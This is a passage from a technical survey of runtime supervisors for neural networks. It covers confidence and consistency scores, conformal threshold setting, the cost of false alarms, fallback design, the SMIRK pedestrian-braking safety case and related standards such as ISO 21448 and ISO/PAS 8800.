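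Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. Let γ be the margin, the difference between the two largest raw class scores, and let d be the distance by which a change to the image moves the whole list of raw scores. For the label to flip, the leading score and a rival must together close the gap γ. Two scores can close at most √2 · d, so a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 · d.

For example, if the two largest raw scores are 6 and 2, the label can't flip unless d is at least 2.83. The supervisor can already compute the margin γ from the original image, so the altered copies help only if wrong answers tend to have a larger d than right answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this and found that d predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The labels that flip are mostly those with small margins, which already had low confidence in the plain output.

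The same inequality also gives a check that needs much less computation. Engineers apply the six changes to a set of sample images, which need no labels, and record the largest √2 · d for each image. They then set a threshold that only 5% of these values exceed. In operation, the supervisor certifies any image whose margin is above the threshold, without making altered copies. If the new images resemble the samples, at most 5% of them should be certified and still flip. In 84 runs, the actual rate was never above 0.3%. The check certified 23% of the images on average, and the networks were right about 98.9% of those, compared with 82.6% of the rest. But for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it certified barely 1%.

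Neither the certificate nor the consistency score guarantees a correct label. On scans of the retina, one network was right 63% of the time, yet 91% of its labels stayed the same under the changes. It recognised 12% of the scans that showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels on those scans were as stable as its other labels. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. Correcting for such differences in the frequency of each diagnosis raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% across all the networks in this part of the study.

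### Where the extra signals help

The consistency score added information when the network's confidence was unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the networks were far too confident, and consistency detected errors better than the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring was the most useful change to the images, probably because it removes some of the noise and shows whether the label depended on it. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score only on ordinary images, it gained less than 0.01 under noise, so engineers would need labelled examples of the noise in advance to benefit.

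The advantage was clearest on attacked images. The table compares how well four scores tell ordinary images from unfamiliar or attacked ones, across 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Movement" is how far the activation vector before the output shifts under the six changes.

| Score | House numbers | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
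| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Consistency score | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Movement of activations | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Softmax confidence fails on attacked images because the attack makes the network confident in the wrong class. On unfamiliar images that haven't been attacked, it matches or beats the distance score. In the ambiguity test, however, surprise adequacy did much better than softmax on invalid images, so the advantage of distance depends on the network and the images.

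These attacks targeted only the network. When Kalita and Singh designed one that also kept the label stable under the six changes, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09. But this attack changed the network's answer only 6% of the time, compared with 98% before, so an attacker could rarely both fool the network and escape detection. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the supervisor is secure.

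Averaging the answers may be a better use of extra runs than measuring how much they disagree. When Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image, the AUROC for detecting errors on the CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0.920 to 0.939. No other score based on altered copies beat plain softmax there. On a separate group of 13 networks, averaging only matched softmax. Their small ensembles also gained almost nothing (0.854 against 0.851), but the members differed only in their last layer and so probably made many of the same mistakes.

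Another option is to keep softmax and add a second signal. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a method called SIRC, which supplements softmax confidence to separate unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones, and reports that it matched or beat the largest softmax output across several datasets and networks. Keeping softmax fits the result of the ambiguity test, where it caught the images that surprise adequacy missed. For ordinary errors, however, a team should first measure how well the plain softmax output does on its own network, since several scores that take more computation have failed to beat it.

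## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the fallback

Engineers usually have to choose a supervisor's threshold without knowing what the bad inputs will look like. Xiao and colleagues chose Dissector's threshold by maximising the F1-score, which requires labelled errors. Weiss and Tonella advise against this because errors collected before release may not represent those that occur in operation. They instead set the threshold using only false alarms.

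To set the threshold, engineers run the network on data it did not train on and sort the supervisor's scores for the correct predictions. If there are 1,000 correct predictions and the tolerated false alarm rate is 5%, they set the threshold just above the 950th lowest score, so that the 50 correct predictions with higher scores trigger false alarms. SelfOracle sets the threshold using a curve fitted to the scores instead of a sorted list.

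In later work, Weiss and Tonella describe the alternative of also collecting invalid inputs and setting the threshold where it best separates them from valid ones, but realistic invalid inputs aren't always available. Weiss and Tonella also suggest keeping the threshold adjustable after release, since some users will accept more interruptions in exchange for fewer errors.

The tolerated false-alarm rate holds only when conditions resemble those of the held-out data. On the corrupted digits in the previous section, a threshold meant to reject 10% of correct answers instead rejected about 38% of them.

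### What conformal calibration adds

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turns the sorted list into a guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. It assumes that a new correct prediction is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. With 99 held-out scores, the new score is then equally likely to take any of 100 ranks. If the threshold is the 95th lowest held-out score, the new score exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. In general, for n scores and a tolerated rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

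k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With fewer than 19 scores and a rate of 5%, k is larger than n, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a supervisor could meet it with false alarm rates of 2% by day and 20% at dusk, if dusk is rare enough.

A low false alarm rate per check can still add up over a robot's whole run. At ten checks a second and a false alarm rate of 1%, almost every one-minute run would contain a false alarm if the checks were independent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. The simplest way to do this is to set the threshold from the highest score in each successful calibration run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this method as conservative. One difficult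 moment, such as grasping an object, can raise the threshold for the entire run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold that changes during the run.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a machine in daily use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, warns that successive measurements are correlated, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot shift the data. Treating each run as one unit deals with correlation within a run, but not with drift between runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* applies its thresholds to tasks that were not in the calibration data. Successful runs scored similarly on old and new tasks, which is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover the new tasks.

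A limit on false alarms does not limit missed errors. A supervisor that rejected a random 5% of predictions would satisfy it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) guarantees the opposite rate, so that among the situations that call for an alert, only a small chosen share pass without one. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do this for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiing run. For a chosen risk δ and N recorded faults, they prove that

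probability of a missed fault ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of faults in operation differs from that of the recorded faults. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Nobody can calculate it in advance for unseen conditions. Even if TV is 0, limiting the total to 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, because with fewer the supervisor would have to reject everything.

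### When errors are rare

Even a well-calibrated supervisor can raise mostly false alarms if the network seldom errs. Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of errors and rejects 2% of correct predictions, which is close to SelfChecker's average. The table shows what happens over 10,000 predictions for two networks, one wrong 5% of the time and the other 0.1%:

| | 5% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
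| Errors caught | 300 of 500 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 190 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 61% | 3% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 2.1% | 0.04% |

For the better network, a person who reviews the alarms would find one real error in about 34 cases. If e is the network's error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

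c·e / (c·e + f·(1 − e)).

For half of the better network's alarms to be correct, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate f from 2% to 0.06% without catching fewer errors. They would also need many thousands of correct predictions to measure a rate that low, since 1,000 would produce less than one false alarm on average.

### Counting errors and lost answers together

The S₁ score from the previous section gives equal weight to the accuracy A on accepted inputs and the share Δ of inputs accepted. Weiss and Tonella also define a general version with an adjustable weight β:

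S_β = (1 + β²) · A · Δ / (β² · A + Δ)

The score gives more weight to accuracy when β is below 1 and to acceptance when β is above 1. The choice of β can determine whether the supervisor improves the score. In the example with 5% errors, the supervisor raises accuracy from 0.950 to 0.979 and lowers acceptance from 1 to 0.951. S₁ falls from 0.974 to 0.965, so by this measure the system performs better without the supervisor. With β = 0.5, the score rises from 0.960 to 0.973. Engineers therefore need to know roughly how much harm an error and a rejection each cause before they pick β.

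Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure those consequences directly. They assign each situation one value for safety and another for progress with the system's task, then compare averages:

- Safety gain is safety with the supervisor minus safety without it.
- Residual hazard is safety with a perfect network minus safety with the supervised one.
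- Availability cost is task progress without the supervisor minus progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unsupervised network. If all errors are equally dangerous and all rejections of correct answers are equally undesirable, the three measures are the shares of predictions that are rejected errors, accepted errors and rejected correct answers. In the example with 5% errors, these shares are 0.030, 0.020 and 0.019. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a driving supervisor.

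The results can differ greatly when the values describe what happens to the machine. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The supervisor checked for low contrast and for detections that appeared too suddenly. Over 53 simulations with different image faults, the per-image figures looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065.

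The researchers then counted accidents and driving time. The supervisor prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four of eight, and reduced availability by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car and ended its run, so a single false alarm could eliminate nearly all the driving time. The researchers also assumed that the car could stop instantly, which favours the supervisor.

In the drone example, a false alarm could be dangerous. After the drone loses its position, a network proposes landing sites, and the supervisor can reject them. If no site is left, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The supervisor removed 80.5% of the hazard when each site was judged separately, but only about a third (0.108 of 0.320) when the hazard was measured where the drone would come down, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse options.

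Ferreira and colleagues recommend this kind of system-level evaluation and note that a simulator can replay the same scene with and without the supervisor.

### Three supervisors on a runway

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector, with three supervisors in series: the ODD check on position and attitude, the check on image statistics, and boxes around the network's recorded activations. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. For a detection to count as correct, the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles had to be at least 70% of their combined area.

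The three supervisors together cut the share of images with an undetected error from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last follows from the published results:

| Supervisors | Undetected errors | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
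| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and boxes | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The supervisors halved the undetected errors mainly by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors on 12.0% of all images, not much more than the 10.5% left by the supervisors. Of the results they accepted, 17.7% were still wrong. Only the boxes were clearly better than chance at picking out errors, with 38% of their alarms correct. The ODD check and the image statistics were correct in 22% and 21% of their alarms, hardly above the network's error rate.

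This slightly undervalues the ODD check. Some of the lost availability is deliberate, because an aircraft outside its stated conditions should not rely on the network even when the network is right.

The researchers then corrupted the images in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the ODD check could not help. Each of the last two columns gives the errors caught, then the correct results rejected, again as shares of all images:

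| Corruption | Errors without a supervisor | Image statistics | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9%, 67.9% | 3.9%, 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6%, 18.4% | 4.7%, 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1%, 66.6% | 8.0%, 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0%, 13.4% | 6.2%, 10.8% |

On noisy images, the image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. Under light noise, the network still classified two in three images correctly. The boxes caught at most an eighth of the errors at any noise level. Under medium frosted blur, the two supervisors together caught less than a third of the errors.

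Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. That seems reasonable for heavy noise but less so for fog. Overall, they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

The usual fallback for a machine that moves is to stop somewhere safe, but there may be nowhere safe to stop when the alarm goes off. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that relies on a camera to avoid obstacles. If the neural network that processes the camera's images fails, the drone should land, but it might be above a busy road.

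Their controller therefore plans two paths at every step. One continues the mission, and the other ends in a "recovery set", a set of states in which the drone stays safe without the network, such as standing on the ground away from the road. The second path can use only sensors that still work after the failure, such as those for speed and tilt. Both paths must begin with the same command, so the drone can always switch to the fallback at the next step.

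In simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching safe ground on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing path only after the network had failed, had to crash-land in the road area. The simulations assumed a perfect supervisor, so they tested the planning but not the alarm.

### Human review and corrected inputs

If there is time, a person can take over or supply a better input. Human review is likely to be the safest option in many offices and hospitals, but the reviewers' workload depends on the number of alarms. If they have to check 34 cases for each real error, they may stop paying attention. There may also be no one on duty, a point that Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues use in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* to argue for automatic correction.

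The tool SelfChecker++ redraws a rejected image with a generative adversarial network and runs the classifier on the new version. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to draw images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In one example, the classifier read a crooked 7 as a 1. The redrawn digit had straighter lines, and the classifier read it correctly.

SelfChecker++ raised alarms on 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones. On attacked images, its suggested labels were right 69.57% of the time on average, compared with 51.20% for the original SelfChecker. However, a generator trained to produce only the known classes will presumably turn an unknown object into one of them, which could hide the reason for the alarm.

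*A Framework for On the Fly Input Refinement for Deep Learning Models* (Rathnasuriya, 2025) reports that the code tool CodeImprove corrected 23.1% to 39.9% of the wrong predictions by rewriting the rejected programs, and made at most 2.6% of the correct predictions wrong.

The benefit of rewriting also depends on how often the network is wrong. If the highest of these rates applied to a network that was wrong on 5% of 10,000 programs, rewriting would fix about 200 wrong answers and spoil about 247 correct ones. Rewriting corrected fewer than four in ten errors, so the network must have been wrong on more than a fifth of the programs for rewriting to gain the 8.78 percentage points reported earlier.

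### Passing difficult inputs to a larger model

Weiss and Tonella's design, BiSupervised, uses supervisors to save money as well as to catch errors. A small network on the user's device processes every input first. If its confidence is high enough, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the system sends the input to a large remote model, and a second supervisor checks that model's answer. If confidence in that answer is also too low, the system gives a warning or uses another fallback.

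In a wildlife camera, for example, the small network can recognise an empty scene without help. An image of a deer in fog goes to the large model, which identifies the animal. If mud covers the lens, neither model is confident, and the park's staff receive a warning.

They tested the design on four tasks. Requests to the large model can be expensive, at up to $0.48 each for GPT-3 at the time. The last column shows the share of inputs that the system had to send to the large model to roughly match its accuracy:

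| Task | Small network alone | Large model alone | Inputs sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 79.4% | 89.5% | 55% |
| Sorting software issues | 71.1% | 82.3% | 60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.8% | 85.2% | 60% |
| Answering questions about a text | – | 69.5% | 33% or 38% |

The figures for software issues are F1-scores, and the paper gives both percentages for the last task. The system avoided at least 40% of the remote requests with little or no loss of accuracy. On the question task, it reached 72.2% while sending 59% of the questions to the large model. This was better than the large model alone, because the small network got some questions right that the large one got wrong. Weiss and Tonella chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so an engineer who has to set one in advance may do slightly worse.

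The second supervisor also helped on most tasks. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms and half the ImageNet photographs sent on, the system accepted 85% of the photographs and got 89% of those right. The small network with its own supervisor accepted 77% and got 79% of those right.

The exception was a version of the question task that included questions the text didn't answer. At the same false alarm rate, the system accepted 81% to 84% of the questions, but only 34% of its answers were right. The small network with its own supervisor accepted 65% and got 39% right. One likely reason is that the second supervisor doesn't check answers the first has accepted, so it can't reject the wrong ones, however strict its threshold is.

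A larger model is a good fallback only when the small one fails because it lacks knowledge. If the input itself is ambiguous, running the larger model costs money and doesn't help. Weiss and Tonella tested only ordinary data, so their results do not show how well the design works on unfamiliar inputs.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the fallback to work. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a network that warns a human driver if the car's predicted speed or steering is likely to go wrong within the next two seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 60 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 56 metres, so an automatic brake could just stop the car. A driver who needs one second to react would have only 30 metres left, which is too short to stop.

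Asking a remote model would not help here either. On the question task, the large model took 0.71 seconds on average, during which the car would travel 21 metres. BiSupervised reduced the average delay to 0.25 seconds when it sent a third of the questions to the large model, because the small network handled the rest alone. But the difficult inputs it sends on have to wait for both models. CodeImprove took 50 to 59 seconds per program, which is acceptable for a security check before release but not for controlling anything that moves.

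Reducing false alarms can also delay the true ones. If a score rises gradually, a higher threshold means a later alarm. Averaging over recent measurements also delays the alarm, and the supervisor for two-armed robots smooths its score over 50 of them. Tests of supervisors should therefore account for timing. In the guarantee that Sinha and colleagues prove, a fault counts as missed unless the alarm comes by the first step at which the network's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate.

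## Using supervisor evidence to judge dependability in operation

A supervisor decides whether the system may use each individual prediction, but whoever approves the system needs to know how often it will act on a wrong prediction over months of use. That rate can't be estimated from the supervisor's log alone, because the log records which predictions the supervisor accepted but not which were right. Engineers have to label a sample of the accepted inputs to estimate it.

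### From single verdicts to an error rate

The error rate in operation depends on the conditions the system meets. For each condition, let w be its share of all inputs, a the share of those inputs that the supervisor accepts, and e the error rate among the accepted ones. The share of all inputs on which the system uses a wrong prediction is

Σ w·a·e,

and dividing this by Σ w·a gives the error rate among accepted inputs. These are invented figures for a car:

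| Condition | Share in summer | Share in winter | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 50% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 15% | 20% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Night | 5% | 30% | 50% | 2% |

The share of accepted predictions that are wrong rises from 0.21% in summer to 0.54% in winter, although neither the network nor the supervisor has changed. The acceptance rate falls from 90.5% to 78.5%, which is a useful sign that conditions are different, but measuring the error rate still requires labels. The runway detector's supervisors, for example, rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate among the rest was only slightly lower.

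### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Suppose engineers label 3,000 accepted inputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If a sample of about 3,000 inputs contains no errors, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. With any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. For n inputs without an error, the upper bound is approximately 3/n. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to 0.16%.

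At ten frames a second, an error rate of 0.1% allows one wrong frame every 100 seconds. Supporting a bound of one wrong frame per hour requires 108,000 independent frames without an error, and a bound of one per thousand hours requires 108 million.

Video frames are not independent, however. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of driving, and a network that recognises a pedestrian in one frame will very probably recognise the same pedestrian in the next. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the inputs come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n inputs are worth about

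n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 clips of 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are worth about 111, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. A sample without errors gives no way to measure ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each clip once, for a bound of 3%.

The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the sample. Three thousand frames from summer afternoons are no evidence about winter nights. Sampling each condition separately solves this only for conditions the engineers have thought of. Updates cause a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration holds after a material change. Since routine retraining can alter a supervisor's performance, engineers should restart the count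 from zero for each new version of the network.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that installs a network may have nobody to label its images. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that estimates accuracy from the network's outputs. The basic idea is to average the largest softmax output over many images. An average of 0.85 gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

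Because networks tend to be overconfident, this estimate is usually too high. The standard correction divides the raw class scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest output of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Engineers choose T on labelled validation data so that the average confidence matches the measured accuracy, then use the same T on the unlabelled data.

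A single temperature can make a network's average confidence match its overall accuracy while leaving it miscalibrated for every class. Suppose a network labels 80% of images "mole" and the rest "melanoma", and its "mole" labels are correct 88% of the time and its "melanoma" labels 98% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If a temperature brings the average confidence to 0.90 for both labels, that confidence matches the overall accuracy but is too high for "mole" and too low for "melanoma". Networks trained on few examples of one class often show this pattern, because they mistake the rare class for the common one much more often than the reverse.

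MOVAL therefore fits separate parameters for each class, which also lets it estimate measures other than accuracy. For instance, if 100 images labelled "mole" each have a corrected melanoma probability of 0.03, the network has probably missed about three melanomas. The most accurate version combines several confidence scores. Li and colleagues report that, across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL's estimation error was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods on real-world classification and less than half of theirs on segmentation, where the network labels every pixel.

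These are good results for the problem MOVAL mainly addresses, a change in how the data were acquired, such as a different scanner. The method still assumes that a correction fitted on the old data suits the new data. That assumption fails if the change makes the network confident in wrong answers, as added noise did in Kalita and Singh's experiments. An estimate that is off by one percentage point is also precise enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, but not to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

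SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced, checks for changes in the inputs instead. It collects recent inputs in a buffer and compares them with the training data using the empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of values at or below each point. For example, if 20% of the training images have a brightness of 0.3 or less but 70% of the buffered images do, the gap at that point is 0.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of the simplest measures of this type, is the largest such gap at any point. To check whether a gap is more than chance, SafeML recomputes the distance on many random resamples of the data. If the distance is small, the system continues to use the network's output and stores the result for later reports. If it is too large, a human operator steps in.

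*Keep your Distance* (2022) reports that accuracy tends to be lower when this distance between the inputs and the training data is larger. Researchers have applied SafeML to detecting network intrusions, recognising German traffic signs and, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), inspecting wind turbine blades with drones. One version computes the distances from the last layer's features instead of the inputs.

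Engineers can rank batches using a correlation alone, but to decide when to call the operator they need to know how much accuracy falls at a given distance, which differs between kinds of change. The network in the brightness experiment still labelled four in five images correctly at double brightness. *Q-SafeML* (2025) lists threshold tuning as a remaining challenge. SafeML also can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If attackers learn to imitate ordinary network traffic, the distance stays small while the detector misses more attacks.

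### Why the failure rates do not multiply

A tempting argument for a supervised system runs as follows. The network is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the supervisor misses 5% of bad inputs, so only 0.05% of inputs lead to an undetected error. The correct formula looks similar:

P(undetected error) = P(network wrong) × P(supervisor accepts, given that the network is wrong).

The last factor, the supervisor's miss rate, has to be measured on this network's own errors, in the conditions where the system will operate. A test on unfamiliar images measures a different quantity. Suppose the supervisor misses 5% of errors on unfamiliar images, but half of the network's errors are on images that look familiar, and the supervisor accepts all of those. It then accepts 52.5% of the errors. With a network error rate of 1%, the rate of undetected errors is 0.525%, more than ten times the first estimate of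 0.05%.

Dependability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two components that were supposed to protect each other. Shared training data are an obvious cause, since the mislabelled cyclists that mislead the network also look normal to the supervisor. Relying on the same network can also cause supervisors to fail together. On VGG-16, all three supervisors that Henriksson and colleagues tested did worse than chance on random noise. Requiring all three to accept each input would have provided very little protection, despite the apparent redundancy.

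Ordinary hardware has the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. The link between learned components is harder to find because it may be a gap in the data, such as a kind of scene that nobody collected.

### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a neural network with a runtime supervisor. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its central requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

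SMIRK has two hazards, and both can be fatal. It can miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver is still in charge and can brake. It can also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The supervisor exists to prevent ghost braking, which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the camera image to the object detector YOLOv5. If the network reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks the part of the image around the detection, and a set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible. The brakes engage only if the detection passes both checks. The supervisor therefore can't reduce ghost braking without some risk of rejecting a real pedestrian, in which case the car would not brake automatically.

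The autoencoder learned from the network's training images, which showed three simulated adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. It compresses each image to 1,024 numbers, and the supervisor rejects the detection if the mean squared reconstruction error is above 0.004. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That worked for nightfall and heavy fog, but an odd object on the road changed the error too little. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better.

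For the final verification, engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, and cubes and pyramids as stand-ins for objects that should not trigger the brakes. The limits in the table are those in the written requirements:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
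| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The supervisor rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. Without it, SMIRK would have exceeded the limit on false detections. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children whose position the network had marked inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

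Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. Under the written requirement, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may contain more than one miss, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. The network alone meets both limits, but with the supervisor it meets only the 3% limit.

The new misses came from 2,762 correct detections that the supervisor rejected, and the published counts imply that all of them were within 50 metres of the car, where a miss is most dangerous. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of them, or 92%. The stated operating conditions explicitly include this type of pedestrian, and the network recognised him almost perfectly. The supervisor presumably rejected him because he was unfamiliar, being unlike the three adults in the training images. An earlier internal test had not revealed the problem, because with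 two other adults the supervisor raised the share of missed pedestrians only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

Once the supervisor rejects an object in even one frame, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. This makes such rejections more serious, because one bad frame can cancel the braking altogether.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 encounters with geometric shapes, or when the team repeated them with small random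 changes. Even if these 26 runs were independent, they would support only an upper bound of about 11% on the rate of ghost braking.

The number of verification images overstates how much independent evidence they provide about SMIRK. The 208,884 images come from 1,888 simulated scenarios, about 111 images each, and show only three human figures. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which is why Borg and colleagues kept all the frames of a video together when they divided the development data into training and validation sets. For judging whether SMIRK recognises people it has not seen before, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 200,000.

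The safety claim for SMIRK applies only on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The supervisor is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, because the autoencoder could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range. The claim does not cover deliberate attacks, and the developers insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated world contains only the objects that the engineers put there, so the tests provide little evidence about the variety of things that could cause ghost braking on a real road.

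### What the standards ask for

The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a network that mistakes a pyramid for a pedestrian. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers are supposed to discover unknown unsafe scenarios and then reduce the risk in the known ones.

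Henriksson and colleagues argue that for a car's camera network, this process should lead to a requirement for a supervisor, because unfamiliar surroundings are a major hazard. Engineers can also search for unknown scenarios by reviewing the rejected inputs in a supervisor's log, but these won't include the confident errors that the supervisor accepted.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues when industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. ISO must convert a PAS into a standard within six years or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the period after a vehicle's release, when manufacturers have to watch for hazards that testing missed.

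Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, complained that documents such as ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not explain how to evaluate a safety measure for a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation at the time, so the criticism is firmer for ISO 21448. He proposed using the risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among accepted inputs at every possible acceptance rate. If a safety requirement allows 1% errors, engineers can read off how many inputs the supervisor may accept. The curve is only as good as the labelled data behind it, but it converts a supervisor's score into error and acceptance rates, which safety engineers can use in requirements.

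The guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more specific and separately covers monitoring of the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the scene. Germany's DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML as a technique. This citation helps an engineer justify choosing SafeML, but the engineer still has to show that it works on the system in question.

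### A guard that engineers can verify

Safety monitors are traditionally simple, because a simple component is easier to make reliable, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. An autoencoder with millions of possible inputs hardly fits that description. The Simplex approach keeps the guard simple by giving it a narrower task. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for self-driving cars, checks only whether an obstacle exists. A laser scanner measures the shape of the scene, and a conventional algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

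y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the guard would always detect an object 0.7 metres high at 50 metres. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 28 metres per second, if one ignores the reaction time. Below that speed, the guard can prevent the collision even if the neural network sees nothing.

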